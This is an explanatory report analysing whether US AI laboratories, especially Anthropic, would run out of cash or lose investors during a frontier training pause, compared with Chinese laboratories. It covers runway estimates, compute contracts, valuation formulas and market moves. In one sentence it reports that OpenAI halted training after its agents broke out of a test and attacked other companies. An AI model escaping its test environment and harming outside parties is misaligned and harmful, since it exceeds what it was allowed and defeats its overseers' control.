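# How US and Chinese AI companies would fare financially in a pause on frontier training

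## Why might a pause hurt one country's AI industry more than the other's?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier laboratories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They train each new model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked for a training pause, during which companies would stop training models more capable than today's but could go on selling the ones they already have.

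One objection to a pause is that the US AI industry would run short of money before China's did. The US industry depends on investors and customers, who can stop investing and buying. According to this objection, Chinese state funds would keep Chinese laboratories staffed and equipped until training resumed, so China would restart in a stronger position than the US. The objection is about financial endurance, which is how long a company or sector can keep its staff, computing capacity and access to new money during a pause. It needs different evidence from the more familiar worry that China would keep training while the US slowed down, which *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls "a common intuition". Nobody has observed a long pause, so any claim about its financial effects is an inference from company accounts,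 market reactions and halts in other industries.

### The claim, link by link

Spelled out, the financial claim is a chain:

1. Training of more capable models stops.
2. Investors mark down US AI companies, because much of their value rests on models that do not exist yet.
3. Money leaves the sector faster than new money replaces it (capital flight).
4. US laboratories run short of cash, and some fail or merge, which leaves fewer companies (consolidation).
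5. Chinese laboratories meanwhile live on state money, keep their people and chips, and restart ahead.

The claim depends on all five links. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about one in six.

A pause might be too short or too partial to matter, depending on its terms. If investors did mark AI companies down, share prices and private valuations would fall on days when a pause looked likelier. Small or brief falls would count against the claim; in September 2026, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 3% in a day on talk of a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. A company loses no cash when its share price falls, and suffers only when it next has to sell shares or borrow. If laboratories could still raise money on tolerable terms after a markdown, falling prices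 would not lead to capital flight.

Whether AI labs would fail during a pause depends on their finances. A lab that can cover its costs with revenue from existing models would not urgently need new investors. Mergers are also weaker evidence than they seem that a pause would hurt the US industry more than China's, since a takeover by a rich US cloud company would keep the lab's staff and chips in the US industry. The acquired company's shareholders might lose heavily without China gaining anything.

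The argument that Chinese laboratories would overtake American ones depends on two claims. The first is that state money reaches the laboratories and would keep reaching them while they had little to show for it. This would be wrong if their accounts showed mostly private funding, or if public funders cut back in a lean year. The second is that the laboratories are capable of overtaking. ChinaTalk, drawing on estimates by the research groups Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow so closely, using methods such as training on the output of US models or buying older training data cheaply. If these estimates are roughly right, a stop in American progress would slow the Chinese laboratories too, however safe their funding.

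### Why a crash is a poor model of a pause

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, makes a closely related argument about a market crash. In its scenario, models stop improving, companies cannot show a profit, and investors lose faith. US companies are severely squeezed. They lay off skilled staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts for reliable income, giving up ordinary consumers and poorer countries. China is "more insulated", though not "watertight", because it combines state investment, subsidies and private capital, and favours small, cheap models that anyone may download. Its companies take over the markets the Americans have left. Each layer of Chinese technology that a country adopts makes switching more expensive, and Chinese systems become the standard across much of the world.

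The commentary gives no figures for how much Chinese laboratories receive from the state, and it describes itself as "only one hypothetical future". Its scenario is also mainly about customers. China wins by selling cheap models widely, which does not mean it would be ahead at the frontier when training resumed. The scenario also starts with a plateau in AI progress that has not arrived. Nine months after the commentary appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

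Part of the reasoning about a crash also applies to a pause. A training pause would impose the plateau that Chatham House expected to occur naturally, and investors who had paid for steadily better models would get none for a while. But in a crash Chinese laboratories keep training and can use the American slump to catch up, whereas an agreed pause binds them too. A crash also leaves US laboratories with less money when they must still pay for the next model or fall behind. A pause would suspend that competition and, with it, one of their largest expenses. Investors would probably also value the technology differently. In a crash they have decided that it is worth less than they thought, but if governments stopped training because the models had become too powerful, investors might well conclude that the existing ones were worth more.

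### How a frontier laboratory earns and spends money

An AI lab earns money from models it has already trained, through monthly subscriptions, usage-based fees from businesses, and larger contracts with companies and governments. It spends money on staff, data and computing capacity. It uses that capacity both to serve customers and to train the next model, along with running the experiments that lead up to it, and a training pause stops only the training.

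Laboratories rent much of this capacity from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, are very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies, often heavily indebted, that rent out AI chips. How much a pause would save a laboratory depends on whether its rental contracts are take-or-pay. Under a take-or-pay contract, a laboratory that has signed for $5 billion of capacity a year owes $5 billion even if the chips sit idle.

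A hypothetical laboratory has $30 billion in the bank, earns $40 billion a year and spends $60 billion: $30 billion on computing for training, $20 billion on computing for customers and $10 billion on everything else. It loses $20 billion a year, so its runway, the cash in hand divided by the yearly loss, is 18 months. The table shows how this laboratory would fare in a training pause and in a deployment halt, which would also stop it from selling or running existing models.

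| Case (invented figures, $ billion a year) | Revenue | Costs | Result | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | 40 | 60 | −20 | 18 months |
| Training pause, computing contracts can lapse | 40 | 30 | +10 | No limit |
| Training pause, all computing is take-or-pay | 40 | 60 | −20 | 18 months |
| Deployment halt, computing contracts can lapse | 0 | 10 | −10 | 3 years |
| Deployment halt, all computing is take-or-pay | 0 | 60 | −60 | 6 months |

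The training pause turns the laboratory's loss into a profit if its contracts are flexible, but if they are rigid it saves nothing and leaves the laboratory just as dependent on new investors, with less to promise them. Real companies would fall somewhere in between, because contracts expire at different dates and a laboratory could use idle training chips to serve customers or sublet them. Analysts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September expected existing models to keep serving customers through a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought revenue growth would slow only a little. Anthropic had by then reportedly made a profit for two consecutive quarters, so at least one laboratory may start from a better financial position than the hypothetical one.

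### Who stops, and for how long

Halting deployment is plainly harsher than halting only frontier training, and the argument that US laboratories would collapse within months usually depends on a deployment halt or something close to it. The other terms of a pause matter almost as much.

If both countries pause, no rival releases a better model, so each laboratory's existing products stay current for longer. That should protect revenue, although companies selling similar products may also cut prices to compete. If only the US pauses, customers can move to newer Chinese models. ChinaTalk expects US companies to lose revenue in that case but doubts that much of it would go to Chinese laboratories. A US company that pauses alone faces a more immediate risk, because its customers can switch to another American laboratory.

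Whether a pause has a fixed end date affects lenders and staff. If it is set to end after six months, a lender can work out what the delay will cost. If it has no stated end, nobody can say when the next product will earn anything, so the lender may refuse to renew a loan that would have looked sound with a fixed date. Researchers who joined to build new models may also leave.

The pauses companies have made so far are small. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI stopped training new models after its agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, and resumed before mid-September. Anthropic's pause became widely known on 30 November 2026. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by "at least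 six weeks", from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei warned that he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. This pause is therefore one-sided and partial, and has no fixed end date.

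The delay puts almost no strain on Anthropic's finances. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that the company released two models on 9 November and that no outsider can check either the original date or the new one. The delay also does little to slow the technology. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought this was a slight underestimate.

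Lifland's own proposal is closer to the kind of pause described in the five-link claim. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that this probably requires an international agreement. If he is right, most pauses long enough to exhaust a laboratory's cash would also stop Chinese laboratories. However, Lifland proposes that the US halt AI research and development immediately, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and negotiate afterwards. Until there was a deal, only the US would be paused, with no end date, which is the worst combination for a company trying to borrow.

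### Two mixed funding systems

The US industry gets most of its money from customers, private investors, shareholders and lenders, any of whom can decline to provide more. They can provide very large sums while confidence lasts. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. But the government is also a customer. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Chatham House took as a sign of where US companies would turn if money became tight. Google's AI laboratory is in a different position from companies that sell little besides AI, because it belongs to Alphabet, a hyperscaler with an advertising business to support it.

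China's system is more state-directed, meaning that government bodies, state-owned companies and state banks fund or steer more of it, for policy aims as well as profit. For example, government guidance funds invest public money in chosen industries and are meant to attract other investors. A city might put 1 billion yuan into an AI fund and ask its managers to raise 2 billion more from companies. Yet most of the well-known Chinese model developers are private, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which started with a hedge fund's money. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the US security-research company Recorded Future, estimates that Chinese government-led funding for AI probably exceeded that of US federal and state governments, although China's central government probably spent slightly less than the US federal government. It also concludes that private investment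 in the US "vastly outmatches" China's. If both estimates of public funding are right, China's lead in public money comes from provinces, cities and state-led funds, whose finances are separate from the central government's. The estimates date from May 2025 and don't cover how any of these funders would behave in a pause.

### Where the governments stand

The lab heads who called for restraint in September 2026 did not ask for a training pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and asked for outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was more explicit in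 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not get there first.

President Trump refused even the milder request. He blamed "negative forces" for exaggerated warnings, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), and wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", and according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), the calls for a slowdown came across in China as an American attempt to keep a lead.

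The two governments have since agreed to talk about AI accidents and human control, neither of which concerns the speed of development. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi wants more cooperation on safety, but Trump rejects global regulation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Beijing might still join a pause if Washington proposed one, but Washington has not, so Beijing's response is unknown.

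US chip controls have made agreement harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Institute for Progress had expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. In the US, companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI met officials on 3 December and promised to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published milestones include no limit on training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida later in December.

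## Would US laboratories run out of cash if training stopped?

A laboratory that stopped training would still owe money for most of the chips it trained on, because it reserved them years ahead. How long it could keep paying depends on its cash and its sales of existing models. Outsiders can estimate this best for Anthropic, which had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts.

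### Which costs a pause would stop

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion. A training pause might therefore affect about two-thirds of the computing spending. It would not eliminate all of that spending, because engineers would still use Claude to write code and safety research would presumably continue.

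Stopping the work would save much less than $5.93 billion, because Anthropic usually reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance and most of its contracts require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is capacity rented at short notice. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than its reserved chips could supply, so it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. During a pause, it could serve those customers with chips previously used for training and let the short-term rentals lapse.

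Anthropic could cut staff during a pause, but that would hardly make its cash last longer. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If each cost $1 million a year (an assumption, since pay varies widely), the whole workforce would cost $5.3 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the company owes its suppliers over the next year. Sacking researchers would also leave the company without the people it needed when training resumed.

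The cost of serving customers rises and falls with sales. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and another 19 cents on marketing and on fees to the cloud companies and other partners that resell Claude. That left about 66 cents for everything else.

Put together, these costs give the runway in years:

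**runway = cash ÷ (fixed computing bills + staff and other costs + serving costs − revenue)**

If revenue exceeds the three costs combined, the laboratory will not run out of cash. Most serving runs on chips already counted in the fixed computing bills, so "serving costs" should include only additional expenses, such as resellers' fees and extra chips rented at short notice. For example, if a laboratory rents $50 billion of capacity a year and uses $20 billion of it for customers, its fixed bill is $50 billion. Counting the $20 billion again as a serving cost would make the laboratory look much closer to bankruptcy than it is.

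### Anthropic's cash and its $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic held $131.7 billion on 30 June 2026, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. These figures come from the newsletter thezvi's reading of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it earned. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash, not counting banks.

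Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when the company made its first operating profit, $974 million. In the third quarter revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, citing the first amendment). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching scheme. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

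Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that came from the accounting treatment of convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Anthropic had issued these notes to backers such as Amazon and Google. If an investor lends $1 billion on a note that will convert into a fixed number of shares, and those shares come to be worth $5 billion, the accounts show a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, although the company has paid nothing. If investors had lowered their valuation of Anthropic, the same rule would have produced a gain. The company's ordinary business lost $693 million in those six months, and it took in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid out, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Part of that surplus came from the timing of payments, so it may not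 recur.

Anthropic's November listing almost doubled its cash. The public sale initially raised $81.3 billion, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the underwriters had exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares. That brought the sale to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

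After fees, Anthropic expected about $105 billion from the two sales without the underwriters' option and about $117 billion with it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic expects 104.8 billion net of two operations*. About $4.3 billion of that would go to tax on share awards. Anthropic had about $132 billion at the end of September, so its cash after the listing should be around $245 billion with the option included, provided that its operations since September have not changed the total much.

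### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from about $450 billion to more than $900 billion. The lowest covers only cloud agreements and comes from a draft prospectus that The Wall Street Journal saw in October. The same draft listed more than $600 billion in total infrastructure commitments, with up to $150 billion more under consideration, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*.

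When the prospectus became public, Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* added up the contracts with seven named suppliers and got about $637 billion. Tom's Hardware added to the same contracts about $20 billion of AMD equipment and $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips, neither of which has a fixed price. That brings the total to $782–807 billion. The upper end matches the figure in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), published by The New York Times.

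On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, including some signed since September. A week later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The named contracts with fixed or maximum sums account for only about $644 billion of this, so some $250 billion presumably comes from agreements that the company did not describe individually. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of likely payments with no fixed sum. With those included, Anthropic expects to pay more than $1 trillion.

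In a pause, it could get out of some of these contracts but not others, depending on the supplier. The table's figures come from Tom's Hardware, except the Google figure, which is updated using the November amendment.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Term | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | Five-year leases, most starting in 2027 or later | Only if there is a default |
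| Google | 121.3 | To 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least 110 | To 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
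| Lambda | About 41.3 | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot secure its building in time and either side withdraws |

Anthropic could cut its costs most by leaving its contract with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. At full delivery the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, and Anthropic could be out of it by the middle of 2027. SpaceXAI can cancel too, but in a pause it would have little reason to drop a paying customer. Anthropic's bills from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, could also shrink, though less directly. Anthropic pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale has delivered, and much of the capacity that the two companies have promised does not exist yet. If a pause scared off their lenders and construction stopped, Anthropic would avoid some of its future bills.

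How long Anthropic's cash would last depends more on when its compute payments are due than on their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the first year, since Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes the amount due through 2030 as about half of the total. On that reading, payments rise from $71 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. After that they average $30 billion a year, though they probably start higher and then decline.

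### How long the money would last

Without the underwriters' option, Anthropic would have had $237 billion. If it started with that amount, spent $110 billion a year and kept revenue at $67 billion a year, roughly the third quarter's pace, it would lose $43 billion a year and its cash would last about 5.5 years. If revenue halved and costs stayed the same, it would lose $76.5 billion a year and the cash would last about 3.1 years. The second estimate is slightly low, because resellers' fees would fall with sales. If those fees and the marketing budget together stayed at 19 cents per dollar of revenue, they would shrink by about $6 billion a year, and the cash would last nearly 3.4 years.

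The illustration's weak point is its flat $110 billion computing cost. Anthropic's actual bills start below that and later exceed it, so the payment schedule should replace the assumed figure. The remaining costs have to be estimated from the third quarter, when operating costs were $17.5 billion. About $10 billion of that was computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, and $2.0 billion was the donation charge. That leaves $5.5 billion a quarter, or $22 billion a year, for staff, resellers' fees and everything else.

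The estimates below start with $245 billion in October 2026. They assume that Anthropic cancels nothing, raises no new money and rents no extra chips at short notice.

| Revenue ($ billion a year) | Yearly shortfall to September 2027 | Yearly shortfall afterwards | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 (third-quarter pace) | 25 | 71 | 4.1 years |
| 34 (half that pace) | 59 | 105 | 2.8 years |
| 0 (deployment halt) | 93 | 139 | 2.1 years |

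Anthropic has just raised $117 billion. If a pause only froze its sales, the company could pay its bills until about the autumn of 2030. Even with a complete deployment halt, its money would last about two years. This is evidence against the claim that a halt would ruin the leading US laboratories within months, at least in Anthropic's case.

A pause in the summer of 2026 would have threatened Anthropic much sooner than one in 2027. With the $132 billion it held before the listing, the company would have lasted about two and a half years if its sales had stayed flat.

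These estimates may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. They leave out interest income, which was more than $1 billion in the first half of the year, bank credit lines of perhaps $15 billion, and the option to cancel the SpaceXAI contract. With flat revenue, Anthropic would be only about $12 billion short at the end of 2030. If the schedule counts the SpaceXAI contract in full, cancelling it in mid-2027 would save around $70 billion, and the company would get through its most expensive years with cash left over. However, lenders, suppliers and staff would react to a shrinking balance long before it reached zero, and Anthropic's bonds are already rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

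Anthropic could also conserve cash on the Broadcom chips it leases through a separately financed company. It may pay up to $42 billion of its lease bills by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That would add about seven months to the runway if revenue were flat. But if revenue misses agreed targets, which is when Anthropic would most need the notes, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

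Surviving until 2030 is also easier than paying for computing out of sales. To break even once the larger bills arrive, Anthropic would need revenue of about $139 billion a year, twice its third-quarter pace. Understanding AI estimates that the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A training pause lasting years would probably be worse than that scenario, because the company would be selling a product that no longer improved.

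### OpenAI's missing accounts

Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for it with much confidence, because it filed its prospectus confidentially. Altman has said that it will not list this year, and *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that it does not plan to go public before 2027. The most recent figure in the press is $11 billion of private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which Nairametrics reported on 7 November. We can infer from this what OpenAI could raise, but little about its cash, losses or spending commitments.

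OpenAI's valuation was not far below the roughly $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed, but its funding round raised only about a tenth as much as Anthropic's listing. If OpenAI has large take-or-pay commitments and less cash than Anthropic, a pause would hurt it sooner. A hypothetical laboratory with Anthropic's bills and revenue but only $40 billion in the bank would last about 15 months if sales stayed flat, and about eight if they halved. Whether OpenAI's finances are closer to this hypothetical laboratory's or to Anthropic's is probably the largest unknown in judging whether US laboratories would run out of cash.

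### What the interruptions of 2026 did to sales

All of these estimates depend on revenue. The few interruptions so far provide reassuring but limited evidence.

OpenAI publishes no quarterly accounts, so outsiders cannot compare its sales before, during and after its training pause in the summer of 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that customers did not leave. thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because OpenAI's new model, Astra, was impressive. Investors still put $11 billion into OpenAI within a couple of months.

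The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 was a harsher interruption than a training pause because it halted deployment, though of only one model. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still nearly two and a half times that of the previous quarter, and the company made its first operating profit. Growth slowed to 47% in the next quarter. thezvi offers several explanations other than the withdrawal: customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps the data they send to Fable, a run of unpopular Opus models, stronger competition and a seasonal lull. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation. Company-wide quarterly totals cannot separate the effect of losing one model for part of June from these other factors.

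Interruptions of a few weeks are weak evidence about a pause of years because laboratories have finished models that they have not yet released. A laboratory can stop training in August and still release a model in September that it trained in the spring. Customers have no reason to leave, since the products they use have not got worse, and investors assume that training will soon restart. In a long pause, laboratories run out of unreleased models, and customers start to compare products that have stopped improving.

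Anthropic's present delay to pretraining has the same limits, and the company's listing closed ten days before the delay became widely known. Investors paid $83 a share for a company that, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, plans to use AI to speed up building better AI. Their purchases do not show that they would have financed a laboratory during a pause.

### Would revenue hold for years?

Anthropic's customers could leave quickly, as many have no long-term contract. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges, which fall as soon as a customer uses less. Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Another 5–7% of 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's terms, probably including rival laboratories that were training their own models on Claude's answers. An agreed pause that stopped those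 rivals from training might remove some of that income.

By September 2026, customers who had already been buying from Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This figure is a limited guide to spending in a pause, because Anthropic kept releasing better models during that year. Some of the growth came from customers finding more uses for the models they already had, which a pause would not stop, and some came from new models that could do things earlier ones could not. The accounts do not show how much came from each.

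A pause would also let laboratories sell the computing capacity they had used for training. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. If it moved half of what it spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of the year to serving customers, it would have about 2.25 times as much capacity for them. It could then cut prices by 55% and keep the same revenue, provided that customers bought all of the extra capacity. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because training chips are not always well suited to serving customers and the amount of unmet demand is unknown.

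It seems safer to assume a smaller gain. If chips freed from training had replaced all $5.0 billion of the short-term computing that Anthropic rented in the third quarter, its $567 million operating loss would have become a profit of about $4.4 billion, even with no new customers. A laboratory might well therefore be in better financial health for the first few quarters of a pause than before it.

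Every paused laboratory would have idle chips at the same time. Each would already have paid for them, so selling their use at almost any price would be better than leaving them idle. Serving costs took only 15 cents of each dollar that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, which leaves plenty of room for a price war. Anthropic has recently cut prices without hurting its margins, but a new model made that possible. Opus 5.5 lowered the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a mixture of lower prices and greater efficiency. To cut prices during a pause, the company would have to run its old models more efficiently or accept thinner margins.

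Prices would fall further as weaker rivals caught up. A company that is behind may keep training until it reaches the level of today's best models. If a pause began in January 2027 and Chinese companies kept up their pace, ChinaTalk's estimates of their lag imply that they could match the best American models between summer 2027 and spring 2028. Smaller American companies could also catch up. Customers who now pay extra for the best model would have several to choose from, and assuming that Anthropic's revenue would fall by half would no longer seem extreme.

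Anthropic's larger bills begin in October 2027, in the middle of that period. If its sales had halved by then, it would be losing more than $100 billion a year. Even with the $42 billion of notes that Broadcom has agreed to take, Anthropic would then need new investors or easier contract terms before the end of the decade.

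## Would investors mark down AI companies and take their money elsewhere?

An AI lab that needs new investors during a pause will find out what they think a delayed model is worth. Share prices give some idea of how far investors would mark the company down, but evidence on whether they would still invest has to come from records of what companies raised or failed to raise.

### What a delay takes off a company's value

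An AI company's value has two parts: P, the worth of the products it already sells, and G, the worth of the models it has not yet built. Investors discount profits that arrive later. At a yearly rate r, a dollar that arrives after d years is worth e^(−rd) dollars today. If a pause pushes back everything the future models would earn by d years, the company's value falls from P + G to:

**P + G·e^(−rd)**

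Investors could plausibly demand a 12% return from a risky technology company. At that rate, a one-year delay costs about 11% of G and a three-year delay about 30%.

A pause may have no end date. Suppose training has the same chance, h, of resuming each year, however long the pause has lasted. The average wait is then 1/h years, and averaging e^(−rd) over the possible restart dates multiplies G by h/(h + r). G falls by about 19% if the average wait is two years (h = 0.5) and by about 55% if it is ten years (h = 0.1).

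Fixed delays of two and ten years would cost shareholders 21% and 70%, so they would gain more from an early restart than they would lose from an equally late one. An open-ended pause would therefore hurt them less than a fixed pause of the same average length. It would be worse for lenders, because an early restart earns them nothing extra and a late one may leave them unpaid.

The effect on the whole company depends on how much of its value is G. In late November, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. In the third quarter, its sales were running at $68 billion a year. If investors would pay ten times that for a business that sold only today's models, P would be $680 billion and G would be 55% of the total. At five times, G would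 be 77%. Both multiples are guesses, so the range is rough.

| Length of pause (12% discount rate) | Loss of G | Loss of total value if G is 55% | Loss of total value if G is 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.4% | 1% | 1% |
| One year | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Three years | 30% | 17% | 23% |
| No end date, average two years | 19% | 11% | 15% |
| No end date, average ten years | 55% | 30% | 42% |
| Training never resumes | 100% | 55% | 77% |

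Anthropic's shares have already fallen by this much. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell to $73.85 six days later, a drop of a third, before the company had announced any delay.

A markdown also harms a lab less than its shareholders, because the lab can still raise the same amount by selling a larger stake. A lab worth $1.5 trillion that wants to raise $50 billion has to give new investors a stake of about 3.2%. After a 30% markdown, it would have to give them about 4.5%.

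### What the formula leaves out

G is what future models will earn minus what they will cost to train. The formula assumes that a pause delays both, but under take-or-pay contracts companies would still have to pay on the original dates. Suppose future models will earn $1,000 billion and cost $400 billion, both in today's money, so that G is $600 billion. If a one-year pause delays both, G falls by 11%, to $532 billion. If it delays only the earnings, G falls by 19%, to $487 billion. But a pause might also eliminate some costs, because a laboratory could skip a model that it would have trained only to keep up with a rival.

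The formula also assumes that the future market will still be there when training resumes. That may be roughly right in an agreed pause, although followers would catch up with the leaders and P would shrink as prices fell. In a pause that bound only US companies, rivals could take part of the market permanently. If they took a fifth of it during a one-year pause, G would fall by about 29%, nearly as much as in a three-year pause that bound everyone.

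The largest omission is probably a rise in the discount rate. A pause would be new and frightening, and investors might demand a higher return for owning AI shares. If a laboratory's future profits are ten years away on average, raising the rate from 12% to 15% takes about 26% off their value, more than twice the cost of a one-year delay. A rise of one percentage point in ordinary interest rates takes about 10% off their value, so it hurts G nearly as much as a year without training. Interest rates moved a great deal in the autumn of 2026, which makes it hard to infer investors' view of a pause from share prices in that period.

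### 14 September 2026

The closest available evidence of how investors would react to slower AI progress comes from Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The table shows that day's closing figures from RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

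| Group of US shares | Change at the close |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers (Philadelphia Semiconductor Index) | −5.9% |
| Computer hardware (NYSE Arca index) | −4.8% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.7% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Communication services in the S&P 500 | +2.8% |
| Software (Dow Jones index) | +3.3% |

Alphabet and Meta both belong to the communication services group, so its rise suggests that they finished the day higher. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in morning trading Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. AMD, Intel and the chip designer Marvell were down between 5% and 6% at that point. The Los Angeles Times gave later prices, with AMD down 4% and Intel down 6%.

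Japan's SoftBank fell 11%, the most among the well-known companies. SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, and Altman had just postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing. That delay may have mattered more to SoftBank's shareholders than slower research.

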